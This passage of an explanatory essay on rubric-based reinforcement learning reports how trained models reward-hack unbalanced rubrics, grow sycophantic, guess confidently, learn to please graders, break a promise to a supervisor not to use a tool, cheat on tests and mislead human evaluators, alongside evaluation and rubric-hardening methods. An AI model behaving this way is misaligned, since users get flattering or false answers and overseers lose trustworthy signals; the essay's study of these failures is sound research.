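Only completeness improved. The answers grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778, or from roughly 350 words to 950. A patient who wants to know whether to keep taking iron tablets would have to search about two pages of text for the answer.

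The judges without the rubric in effect had a brief general rubric of their own, though, and it favored the original model's style. They had instructions to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. Other instructions might have produced a closer result, and no doctors checked the ratings. Still, most patients would probably want what the instructions describe, and each of the three judges separately rated the trained model as less accurate.

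The effect was smaller on HealthBench's prompts, where the overall rating fell by 0.24 points and factual correctness by 0.42. But the same model's HealthBench score rose from 0.21 to 0.31. HealthBench grades with rubrics too, so it can miss the same problems as the rubrics used in training. A rising HealthBench score is therefore weaker evidence of better answers than it seems.

Replacing the weak judge with the strong, more accurate one reduced the drop in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. But even in the best of the four training runs, the trained model won only 37.6% of the comparisons without a rubric.

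### Presence and absence criteria

Mahmoud's team suspects that the rubrics gave too much credit for adding things. An AI classified 12,956 of their criteria. Presence criteria, which reward an answer for containing something, carried 90.2% of the weight, and absence criteria carried 8.6%. During training, the share of presence criteria the model met, by weight, rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

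The model improved most on criteria for safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a doctor, going from 25.6% to 60.4%. Criteria that required a specific factual statement made up about half of the total weight, but the model improved on them only from 21.1% to 33.7%. A model can add the same disclaimer to every answer, but it has to know the particular fact that each factual criterion requires.

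Rubrics tend to be unbalanced in this way because an author can list the facts a good reply should contain, but not every false or irrelevant thing a bad one might. The author can add a general item such as "contains no incorrect statements", but a reply can lose the points for that item only once. Suppose the item is worth 10 points, and each extra sentence has a 20% chance of stating a listed fact worth 5 points and a 10% chance of being false. In a reply without errors, an extra sentence gains 1 point and loses 1 point on average, so there is no reason to add it. After the first false statement, further errors lose no points, so each extra sentence gains 1 point on average.

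The evidence for this explanation is correlational. The researchers followed each prompt through training and found that when answers met more presence criteria, they also tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53), to make more factual claims (0.44) and to make more false ones (0.20). Absence criteria had no relationship with length. Presence criteria had no relationship with the proportion of claims that were false, so the extra errors seem to come from making more claims.

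All of these changed together during training, so something else could have caused the changes. A proper test would train one model on the usual rubrics and another on rubrics that give more weight to absence criteria. Mahmoud's team proposed such experiments but didn't run them.

The HealthBench results can't replace that test, because the model never trained on HealthBench's rubrics. Those rubrics are better balanced, with 22.5% of their weight on absence criteria, but that balance can't explain why the model declined less on HealthBench prompts.

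### Habits that no criterion mentions

The rubrics called for disclaimers, but a habit that nobody asked for can also spread if it tends to appear in answers that score well for other reasons.

Suppose four replies to the patient have GRPO advantages of −1.07, −0.53, 0 and +1.60, and the two best happen to open by praising the question. The replies with praise average +0.80 and the others −0.80, so this training step makes praise more likely, though no criterion mentions it. The effect averages out over many prompts if the pairing is an accident, but if praise and good grades go together across thousands of prompts, the model opens with praise more and more often.

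In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) call this trait hitchhiking. Their mathematics leads to the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how the average of a trait changes when the trait is linked to reproductive success. In training, reward takes the place of reproductive success. When they trained language models with GRPO, the equation's estimates closely tracked the actual changes in the traits.

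The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a similar equation to predict, before training starts, how fast a behavior will spread. The equation requires two measurements. The first is how often the model already shows the behavior. The second is how far answers with that behavior score above the alternatives, in standard deviations within a group, and it determines how fast the behavior's log-odds rise. The log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), so a habit found in 1% of answers starts at −4.6 and one found in 10% starts at −2.2. With the same scoring advantage, the rarer habit takes about twice as long to reach half of all answers, where the log-odds are 0.

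The developers fitted one constant on a single run, then predicted how much each part of the reward would improve in 318 runs. Their predictions correlated with the results at 0.79. They could also predict whether a misbehavior would become more or less common under different reward functions. A developer worried about flattery could therefore sample some answers before training and check whether the flattering ones score higher.

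### Flattery

People tend to like answers that agree with them. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues studied sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. They analyzed about 15,000 human comparisons of AI answers and found that one of the best predictors of which answer people chose was whether it matched the user's own beliefs.

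Reward models learn this preference for agreement along with the useful ones. Sharma's team tested the reward model used for Anthropic's Claude 2 on pairs of replies to users who believed something false. It scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. For the most difficult misconceptions, it scored the agreeing reply above even a well-explained correction almost half of the time. The finished models of that period also tended to agree with users even when the users were wrong. When a user questioned a correct answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

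The researchers measured the preference and the behavior but could only partly connect them. The models were sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must also contribute.

The best-known case involved users' ratings. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, encouraged their anger and endorsed impulsive plans, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

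The new model had done well on OpenAI's usual tests, and users in a trial had liked it. Some expert testers had said that its behavior felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. User ratings plausibly contributed to the sycophancy, but OpenAI didn't publish an experiment that isolated their effect. A user who describes a plan to quit their job may well give a thumbs-up to encouragement and find out that it was bad advice months after the rating was recorded.

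### Length and formatting

The evidence on whether people favor longer answers is mixed, but training can turn a slight preference for length into a strong habit of writing long answers. In *A Long Way to Go*, from 2023, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a reward that depended only on an answer's length. This produced most of the improvement over imitation training that normal preference training had achieved. An AI judge measured the improvement, so some of it may reflect the judge's bias toward long answers.

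The experiment shows that rewarding length alone can produce much of the apparent progress. Ordinary preference training may still teach models other things, because two rewards can lead to similar scores even when models learn different things from them.

Formatting can spread in the same way. If headings help readers of long answers, the reward model may learn to give credit for headings in general. The model being trained could then put three headings and a bulleted list into a reply that needed two sentences. Researchers have measured a mild preference for bold text among graders, but it is still an inference that this is why models format so heavily.

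### Sameness

Training on scores makes a model's answers more alike even when the grader is fair. If β is the strength of the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, the ideal result of training is

$$p_{\text{new}}(y) \propto p_{\text{old}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where *p*(*y*) is the probability of an answer *y* and *r*(*y*) is its reward. Suppose a model writes solemn eulogies half of the time and teasing ones the other half, and graders give them 0.7 and 0.6. With a β of 0.05, the solemn eulogies become *e*² or 7.4 times as likely as the teasing ones, and make up 88% of the total. With a β of 0.02, they make up 99%. A small difference in average taste has almost eliminated a kind of eulogy that many families would prefer.

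Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues found in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023) that models trained with preference-based reinforcement learning handled unfamiliar requests better than models that had only imitated good answers. However, their answers varied much less. Some loss of variety is harmless, since a model should tell every patient the same maximum dose of iron. It does more damage in creative work, or when a user asks for ten ideas and gets ten versions of one idea.

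Graders may add to the problem by preferring familiar text. *Verbalized Sampling*, by Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), found signs of this in preference data. It also found that a model's creative writing was 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse when the prompt asked for several answers with their probabilities instead of a single answer. The model had therefore kept much of its range but rarely showed it by default.

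### Confident guessing

If a test gives a point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model gains by guessing whenever it has any chance of being right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues made this argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), and pointed out that most of the widely used tests grade this way.

OpenAI's article about the work compares two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

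| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

Ranking the two models by correct answers puts o4-mini first, though it made almost three times as many mistakes as the other. The models differ in many ways, so this doesn't prove that grading caused the guessing. But when only correct answers earn points, a guess that might be right has a higher expected score than no answer.

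Rubrics can create the same incentive. If a criterion requires a specific dose, a model will sometimes earn the points by inventing a figure, but never by referring the patient to a pharmacist. Inventing a figure risks losing points only if another criterion penalizes wrong doses.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A guess with a 50% chance of being right then earns −1 on average, so the model does better by declining to answer. This works only if the model can estimate its own confidence and someone can tell which answers are wrong. Errors are easy to identify in answers to short factual questions but much harder to identify in a business plan.

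### Learning to please the grader

A model might also learn the more general habit of working out what its grader rewards and providing it. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, nobody can tell such a model from one that is trying to do the task well.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a way to test whether a model puts its grader's preferences ahead of its users'. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that its grader liked one style of code and users liked another, and the second copy learned the reverse. The documents never described how AI models responded to these preferences. If each copy then wrote code in the style its own grader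 liked, the model was putting the grader first.

They first tried this on models they had deliberately trained to please either graders, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified who each model had learned to please, though it struggled with the user-pleasing model on three of four tests.

They then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more strongly. When the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership instead, the results changed much less during training. The later versions had therefore become more responsive to the grader in particular, not just to whatever the documents said.

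A second experiment was about honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a file-editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish its task. These are the shares of attempts in which it broke the promise:

| What the documents taught | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing the task, and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| The grader rewards honesty, and OpenAI's leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

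The late version was less honest than the other when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and more honest when it believed the opposite. Its honesty had come to depend heavily on what it thought would earn a reward, and this was sometimes explicit in its written reasoning.

These measurements come from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The invented grader scored code automatically, so we can only infer that models trained with rubrics or human preferences would respond the same way. The released o3 also had safety training, which these versions lacked.

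The result doesn't seem to hold for every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the blogger vigji (2026) repeated the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. vigji didn't find the effect. Olmo may have had too little reinforcement learning, or the invented documents may not have suited it. Højmark's team had to adjust its documents many times to get reliable results, and warns that a negative result on a new model is hard to interpret.

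Training that rewards cheating seems to strengthen a model's tendency to follow the grader's preferences. In Højmark's study, a version of GPT-OSS-120B that had learned to cheat on programming tests shifted toward the grader's preferred style by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a related experiment from August 2026, in which Anthropic trained a version of Claude on its most flawed training tasks. The model cheated on graded tasks but refused to help with a terrorist plot unless the researchers told it that it was being graded and made the grader clearly visible.

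### When does grader-pleasing win?

A model can earn a high reward without considering its grader, by learning what works on each kind of task. *Physics of RL* uses a simplified mathematical model to study when training would instead favor thinking about the grader. A trick for sorting dates helps only with similar tasks, while working out what the grader checks can help with every kind of task. In the mathematical model, adding kinds of tasks therefore favors trying to please the grader, even if this is very rare at first.

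This argument assumes that thinking about the grader helps on average and that the skill carries over to new tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. If a model has to learn each task properly before it can exploit the grader, the advantage could disappear. The argument also simplifies by treating each attempt as either grader-pleasing or not.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a more general framework called trait selection decomposition. It divides the change in how common a trait is into separate training pressures that researchers can measure, and the team checked it on several kinds of reinforcement learning. It makes the same prediction that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward.

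Varied training is the usual way to keep a model from learning narrow tricks. If it also makes the model more inclined to please its grader, as predicted, developers will have to choose which problem to risk. Nobody has yet shown this effect in a commercial model.

Current models cheat less often. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports results from the security company Gray Swan, which tested models in 25 scenarios where they could cheat. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5.2 4.1%, while several other developers' models had rates above 10%. These rates are encouraging, but they don't measure whether a model is trying to please the grader. A model that recognizes the scenario as a test of honesty can please the grader by being honest. Højmark's team found models reasoning this way when the prompt merely described the grader's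 preferences.

### Adding negative criteria

The most direct way to fix an unbalanced rubric is to add heavily weighted absence criteria. In the earlier 10-point example, the developer could deduct 10 points for every false statement instead of only the first. Adding a sentence would then never raise the score on average, no matter how many errors the reply already contained. A length limit, such as the one Meta's researchers used for paper sections, is cruder but doesn't need a judge.

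To deduct points for every false statement, a judge has to find them all, which is harder than checking whether a reply mentions vomiting blood. A judge that misses half of the errors halves the average penalty. If the penalty is too severe, the model learns to say very little.

More specific negative criteria require the writer to predict the model's mistakes, which may be why the pitfall criteria in Gunjal's rubrics made no difference. Developers can avoid this problem by writing negative criteria after reading the model's answers.

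### Revising the rubric during training

Two methods from 2025 automate that reading. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues had an AI compare answers from the model in training with answers from a reference version, and turn the important differences into new criteria for the existing rubric. If the model in training started to include long, irrelevant lists of other supplements in its answers about iron tablets, the AI could add a criterion against them. Models trained this way improved by up to 8% over models trained on fixed rubrics, on tests including AlpacaEval and ArenaHard.

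*DR Tulu* does something similar for agents that write research reports. An AI reads several reports on the same question and writes criteria for strengths that only some of them have and for faults it notices. A program then discards criteria that give every report the same mark, since they give GRPO no training signal, and keeps those that best separate the reports. The resulting 8-billion-parameter model matched or beat some commercial research agents. The comparison is between whole systems, so it doesn't show how much the changing rubrics contributed.

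Giving more weight to the criteria that best separate answers backfired in the Rubric Dropout experiments, so favoring them needs some caution. Revising the criteria also can't add what the AI writing them doesn't detect. If that AI is biased toward long answers, its criteria will be too. And because the criteria keep changing, a score of 0.7 at step 400 may mean something different from 0.7 at step 100, so developers need a separate fixed test to track the model's progress.

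### Attacking the rubric before training

A developer can also look for the gaps in advance. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, describe a method called RubricArmor that has AI models try to cheat a rubric and then repair it:

1. An attacker writes an answer that should meet every criterion but has a serious defect.
2. A judge checks that the answer gets full marks, and a second judge, without relying on the rubric, checks that the defect is real and serious.
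3. A repair model revises the rubric to catch the defect.
4. The first judge confirms that the bad answer now loses marks, and a reviewer checks that the repair hasn't damaged the other criteria.

The process runs for up to seven rounds and stops early if three rounds in a row produce no accepted repair. In one example, an answer to "What is the capital of France?" correctly names Paris but places it in Asia. The original rubric checked only the name, so the answer got full marks until a repair added a check on the location.

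The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers where one was known to be better. RubricArmor's rubrics gave the better answer a higher score 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for rubrics that an AI wrote in a single attempt. Having the AI write out answers meant to cheat helped. The figure fell to 71.7% when the AI only thought about how someone might cheat, and to 72.8% when it wrote answers without trying to cheat.

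In training, RubricArmor's rubrics gave the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons across three models. But one model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, served as attacker, second judge, repairer and reviewer. If it doesn't recognize that a claim about iron tablets is false, it can't use that claim in an attack or write a criterion to catch it. The attacker also has to guess how a model will cheat, while methods that revise rubrics during training can respond to what the model actually does. The two approaches should work well together, with attacks closing the obvious gaps first and revisions addressing habits that appear later.

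### Training good habits directly

Even a well-repaired rubric covers only one prompt, but honesty matters on every prompt. OpenAI has tried rewarding good general habits directly. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, the company added a small share of realistic conversations to its normal reinforcement learning and rewarded traits such as truthfulness and willingness to admit uncertainty. The model improved on 44 of 53 tests of behaviors such as sycophancy, deception and reward hacking. Training only on health conversations also improved results outside health.

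This is the opposite of training reinforcing a bad habit because it appears in good answers, and it suggests that developers don't need a separate criterion for every fault. But Højmark's results raise the possibility that the model learned that graders reward honesty, rather than learning to value honesty itself. Either kind of model could pass the 44 tests. Developers could tell them apart by repeating the promise experiment on the trained model, using documents that teach it that its grader no longer rewards honesty.

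## Testing whether the model has improved

In January 2026, a model with 14 billion parameters outscored GPT-5 on HealthBench, a medical test whose rubrics were written by physicians. In *RubricHub*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe training the model at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto. They started with Qwen3-14B-Base, which had learned only to continue text, and trained it on rubric scores. Its HealthBench score rose from 22.8 to 69.3 out of 100, compared with 67.2 for GPT-5.

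RubricHub is a collection of about 110,000 prompts and rubrics. AI models such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro drafted criteria for each prompt while looking at a sample answer, and the drafts were then merged. An AI then studied two of the best answers and added harder criteria based on what made them exceptional. The medical rubrics averaged more than 30 criteria. The model was first trained to imitate 30,000 high-scoring answers by GPT-5.1, then went through reinforcement learning with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge.

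Ordinary training for conversation can account for about half of the 46.5-point rise. A model that only continues text is bad at answering patients, and the version of Qwen3-14B that its developer trained for conversation scores 46.7. The other half could come from better medical judgment, or from learning what a HealthBench rubric usually rewards, such as thorough coverage, warnings and follow-up questions.

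Li's team trained a separate model on science rubrics, and its results help to tell these apart:

| Test | How it is graded | Before training | After training | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical model) | Rubrics | 22.8 | 69.3 | 67.2 |
| ResearchQA (science model) | Rubrics | 54.9 | 86.2 | 77.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science model) | Answer key | 38.8 | 58.5 | 85.7 |

The science model beat GPT-5 by almost 9 points when graded with rubrics and lost by 27 when graded with an answer key. Some of that contrast comes from GPT-5 running at its high reasoning setting, which probably helps more with exam questions, and from RubricHub drawing some of its training prompts from ResearchQA. The science model also learned some science, since Qwen's own conversational version scores only 51.1 on GPQA-Diamond. But if the science model understood science better than GPT-5, it would not trail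 by 27 points on science questions.

The medical model has no such answer-key result, but it beat GPT-5 on a second medical test, LLMEval-Med, by 83.2 to 80.0, so the gain isn't limited to HealthBench. Its HealthBench scores for accuracy, completeness and communication also rose together, which Li and colleagues take as a sign of all-round improvement. This is weak evidence, because one judge marks all three with the same rubrics, and a longer answer can gain points on each. They had also removed penalties from the training rubrics, because the judge marked them unreliably and including them lowered the HealthBench score from 66.2 to 63.2. As a result, a false statement lowered the model's score in training only if it also made the answer fail a positive criterion.

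Mahmoud and colleagues later found reward hacking in smaller models they had trained on RubricHub's criteria. One of these models also improved its HealthBench score, even though AI judges without the rubric preferred the original model. This doesn't prove that Li's model has the same problem, but it means we can't tell from its score of 69.3 whether it would give a patient better advice than GPT-5, and I doubt it would.

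### GDPval

A test can avoid rubrics by having professionals compare finished work. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) does this with 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including nursing, law and real estate. People with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks based on their own work, and a typical task takes a professional about seven hours. One task, described in The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025), requires a mechanical engineer to design a test bench for a cable winding system and deliver a 3D model and a slide presentation.

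For the 220 tasks that OpenAI made public, other experts in the same occupation saw the request, the reference files and two or more unlabeled pieces of work, one of them by a professional. They ranked the work and explained their choices. Each model attempted every task three times and three experts graded each attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. A comparison took over an hour on average, so grading one model could take one person about a working year.

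Agreement between two experts was 71%. OpenAI scored a win for the model as 1, a loss as 0 and a tie as 0.5, and measured agreement as 1 minus the difference between the two experts' scores. If one expert called a tie and the other chose a winner, that counted as half agreement. The figure isn't corrected for agreement by chance, and it is highest for weak models, whose work nearly everyone ranks below the professional's.

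OpenAI also built an automated grader from GPT-5, which agreed with the experts 66% of the time, close to the 71% rate at which the experts agreed with each other. But the grader did worse on the work of OpenAI's own stronger models, the ones OpenAI would most want to test. Patwardhan and colleagues suspect that the grader favors output from models like itself, and they still recommend human graders.

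In the original results, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying 47.6% of its comparisons. According to the experts, Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they hadn't fully followed the instructions, and Gemini and Grok sometimes promised a file but didn't deliver it. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting, and over half of its PDFs contained stray black squares. A prompt telling the model to inspect its files before submitting them eliminated the squares and raised GPT-5's win rate by 5 points without any training.

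The Decoder suggests that the experts may also have given too much credit for neat formatting, since Claude Opus 4.1 won 48% of the time on slide presentations but only 14% on plain text. This is plausible, but plain-text tasks also tend to come from different occupations, which may explain some of the gap. The blinding was also imperfect, because Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok occasionally called itself Grok.

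A win rate also counts all losses equally. OpenAI asked other experts to review the tasks GPT-5 had lost. They rated about 3% of the losses catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, and about 26% unfit for use. Roughly half were acceptable but weaker than the professional's work. In the remaining 23%, the new experts thought GPT-5's work was better.

### Where the scores stand in late 2026

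Models have since passed the professionals on this test. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) gives these shares of wins or ties as of April:

| Model | Wins or ties against professionals |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |

Counting ties as successes slightly inflates the models' scores. A model that won 40% of comparisons, tied 20% and lost 40% would be level with the professionals but score 60%. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that the public leaderboard also gives wins alone. Still, GPT-5.5's score of 84.9% means it lost at most 15.1% of its comparisons, so it won more often than it lost unless nearly 70% were ties.

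OpenAI moved away from this measure in later launches. In July, *GPT‑5.6* (2026) instead reported GDPval-AA, a version run by the testing company Artificial Analysis that gives models Elo ratings, like those of chess players. GPT-5.6 Sol had 1,748 points and GPT-5.5 had 1,494, a 254-point lead that on the usual Elo scale means winning about 81% of direct comparisons. The results table in *GPT-6 Astra*, from September, includes neither version. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* puts Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1,866, on a scale the company has adjusted since July. Such ratings compare models with one another, so they don't show how a model's work compares with a professional's.

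GDPx, a much harder test that the research firm SemiAnalysis released in November, suggests what GDPval leaves out. It gives models up to eight hours in a simulated workplace. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* describes a finance task in which a model has to find the facts of a company takeover in about 2,000 files. According to menow.fr's *Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT*, Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest on GDPx with 12%, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon with 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra with 9.6%. Nearly every model scored zero in finance and law.

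SemiAnalysis criticizes GDPval for putting everything a model needs into the prompt. OpenAI had already found that GPT-5 did worse when the prompts were cut to 42% of their length and the model had to work out the rest. The 12% and the 84.9% are compatible because the first measures completed assignments and the second measures preferences. Together they suggest that models are very good once somebody has defined the task and gathered the material, but much less reliable when they have to do that themselves.

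### PRBench

Few developers can pay for a year of expert grading after every training run. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), from the data company Scale AI, is a cheaper test for law and finance in which experts write the rubrics and an AI judge applies them. For this test, 182 professionals wrote 1,100 tasks with 19,356 criteria. One task asks how a bank can keep enough liquid assets during a market shock without selling at a loss. A reply earns 10 points for giving the correct formula for the liquidity ratio and another 10 for naming at least three numerical warning signs.

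A separate group of experts checked the criteria and accepted 93.9% of them. The average kappa between the judge, o4-mini, and two experts was 0.603, compared with 0.589 between the two experts. So the judge marked criteria about as consistently as a third expert would have, at least on the replies in this check, which came from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model trained for weeks against an AI judge may write quite different replies.

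The best scores at release were 0.51 in finance and 0.50 in law. On the "Hard" half of the tasks, they were 0.39 and 0.37. That half consists of the tasks on which the tested models had done worst, so lower scores were expected. Some models scored lower than the leaders despite writing nearly twice as much.

PRBench can help check whether a skill carries over to prompts and criteria written by other people. But it uses the same scoring formula as HealthBench, and a model that has learned to satisfy rubrics in general can do well on both.

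### A testing procedure

No single test catches everything, so a developer should combine several that fail in different ways:

| Test | Failure it catches |
|---|---|
| Grade the answers with a judge from a different model family | The model exploits mistakes peculiar to the training judge |
| Compare old and new answers without the rubric | The model satisfies the criteria but gets worse at what they leave out |
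| Use prompts and criteria from another source | The model has learned the habits of one set of prompts or one rubric writer |
| Have experts compare a sample blind | AI judges share a mistake that people would notice |
| Repeat the cheaper tests throughout training | The model improved and then declined |

The developer should use the same prompts, rubrics and scoring formula with the judge from another model family, as Mahmoud's team did, so that any difference in scores comes from the judges. The warning sign is a gap between the two scores that widens during training, as in the Rubric Dropout study by Yang and colleagues, rather than one that stays constant.

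In the comparison without a rubric, a grader compares answers from before and after training, shown in both orders. This takes little effort, and I think developers wrongly skip it more often than any other test. It exposed the problem in Mahmoud's medical model.

Prompts from another source help only if the model hasn't been trained on them. Akyürek's team keeps a private set of tasks to detect models that have trained on the public ones. Artificial Analysis (2026) also withholds some of its test data to make its index harder for developers to game, and it plans to withhold more.

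Experts should compare the new model with the old one, because beating a professional doesn't show that the latest training helped. To test advice about iron tablets, the developer could show pharmacists both models' replies and ask which is better, why, and whether either is dangerous. The developer should count dangerous replies separately, since a model can win more comparisons while also making more catastrophic mistakes. If a profession already has a standard for accepting work, experts can apply it, as METR's maintainers did when they decided which code changes to merge.

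Testing during training also shows when a problem began. Wang and colleagues, who built judges with known flaws, had an AI agent try to find when reward hacking began from training logs. But a developer who uses test scores to choose the best saved copy of a model needs new prompts for the final test, because the chosen copy probably scored highest partly by luck.

### How many comparisons are enough?

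Suppose experts compare the old and new models on 220 prompts, the size of GDPval's public set, and prefer the new one 54% of the time. The 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.54 \times 0.46}{220}} \approx 0.066$$

or 6.6 percentage points. The true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from 47.4% to 60.6%. Since that range includes 50%, the result doesn't show that the model has improved. It doesn't show that training failed, either. With 220 comparisons, the new model would need at least 125 wins, or 56.8%, to put the whole range above 50%.

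About 600 comparisons would reduce the margin of error to 4 percentage points. Even then, a model with a true win rate of 54% would score above 50% by more than that margin only about half the time. Raising that chance to 80% would take roughly 1,200 comparisons, or more than seven months of full-time grading at an hour per comparison.

Grading a new prompt narrows the margin of error more than having another expert grade the same prompt, because results on the same prompt tend to be similar. GDPval has 1,980 comparisons per model, but they cover only 220 tasks, and a model that is bad at one task will tend to lose all nine comparisons on it. The margin would be 2.2 points if all the comparisons were independent. If the results of two comparisons on the same task correlate at 0.3, for example, the 1,980 are equivalent to about 580 independent ones, and the margin is about 4 points.

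Disagreement between experts also makes real improvement harder to detect. GDPval's experts agreed about 71% of the time, which is the rate expected, ignoring ties, if each expert independently picks the better answer 82% of the time. If the new model is better on 60% of prompts, such experts will prefer it only about 56.5% of the time, so a test with 220 prompts would miss the improvement about half the time.

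Choosing among many saved copies of a model causes the opposite error. If a developer tests 20 copies on 220 different prompts each, and none is better than the original, the highest-scoring copy will still beat the original on about 56% of its prompts, on average.

### Biases that all the graders share

More comparisons reduce random error, but not a bias that all the graders share. With 10,000 comparisons the margin of error is only about 1 point, but it doesn't account for that bias, so the true figure may lie outside it.

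To see why a second judge doesn't solve this, let *q* be an answer's real quality, *s* the bias that two judges share, and *a* and *b* the biases that each has alone. The difference between their scores is

$$(q + s + a) - (q + s + b) = a - b$$

Comparing two judges' scores can't reveal a bias they share, because the bias cancels out in the difference between the scores. Suppose both judges give higher scores to confident, thorough-looking answers, and training makes answers look more thorough while their real quality falls by 4 points. If the shared bias adds 10 points, both scores rise by 6. The developer then sees what looks like independent confirmation that the model improved, even though its answers got worse.

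The other tests don't reliably remove this bias. A judge that gives higher scores to thorough-looking answers will also do so without a rubric and on new prompts. Judges from different companies are trained on much of the same text and often on similar human preferences. Experts share some of these preferences, as GDPval's results for slides and plain text may show.

To detect a bias that AI judges and human experts share, a developer needs cases where the right verdict doesn't depend on anyone's impression. GPQA-Diamond is so informative about RubricHub's science model because it has an answer key. On judgment tasks, the developer can make such cases. For example, they could take a sound reply about iron tablets, change the maximum dose to a dangerous one, and make the false version longer and more confident. If the AI judges and the pharmacists both prefer the false version, their agreement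 about the trained model's other replies is weak evidence that those replies are good. This method works only for biases that somebody has thought to test.

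## When graders cannot tell good work from bad

Planting an error tests whether graders notice a mistake that somebody already knows about. On harder work, nobody may know where the mistakes are, and grades can stop reflecting quality. This happens for three reasons, and more money or more experts help with only some of them.

A grader may be unable to tell good answers from bad because every answer already satisfies the rubric. If all 16 replies about iron tablets meet all ten criteria, the model learns nothing from them under GRPO. In practice the result can be worse, because the only differences in score then come from the judge's occasional errors, and GRPO magnifies them. A developer can fix this by adding harder criteria, as Li Auto's researchers did by having an AI study the best answers, but only if somebody can still say what a better answer would contain.

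Another reason is that graders disagree. Suppose lenders compare two reviews of the baker's business plan, and each lender has a 60% chance of picking the better one. A majority of 25 lenders will pick it 85% of the time. If the reviews are so close that each lender is right only 51% of the time, reaching 85% takes about 2,700 lenders. Hiring more graders can therefore produce finer rankings, but the cost rises steeply. Extra graders don't help when the bank and the baker want different things from a review, because they only measure the split more exactly.

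The most harmful case is an error that most graders miss. If the worse review is so persuasive that each lender picks the better one only 40% of the time, a majority of 25 lenders picks the better review 15% of the time, and a majority of 101 picks it about 2% of the time, so hiring more of the same lenders makes the verdict worse. Lenders with more skill or more time may see the mistake, so paying for them still helps until the work is beyond even the best experts.

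### More convincing, not more correct

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on human approval, produces errors that people miss. They used two tasks with known answers so they could count how often a model fooled people. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs.

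For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on public votes from the website Chatbot Arena, and the other on people's verdicts on similar arguments. For the programming task, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because their graders in a pilot wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program.

Thirty-five experienced readers and ten programming students then judged the models' work on 250 questions per task, without knowing whether it was produced before or after training. They had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

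| Task and training reward | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after | Mistaken verdicts, before | Mistaken verdicts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, public votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

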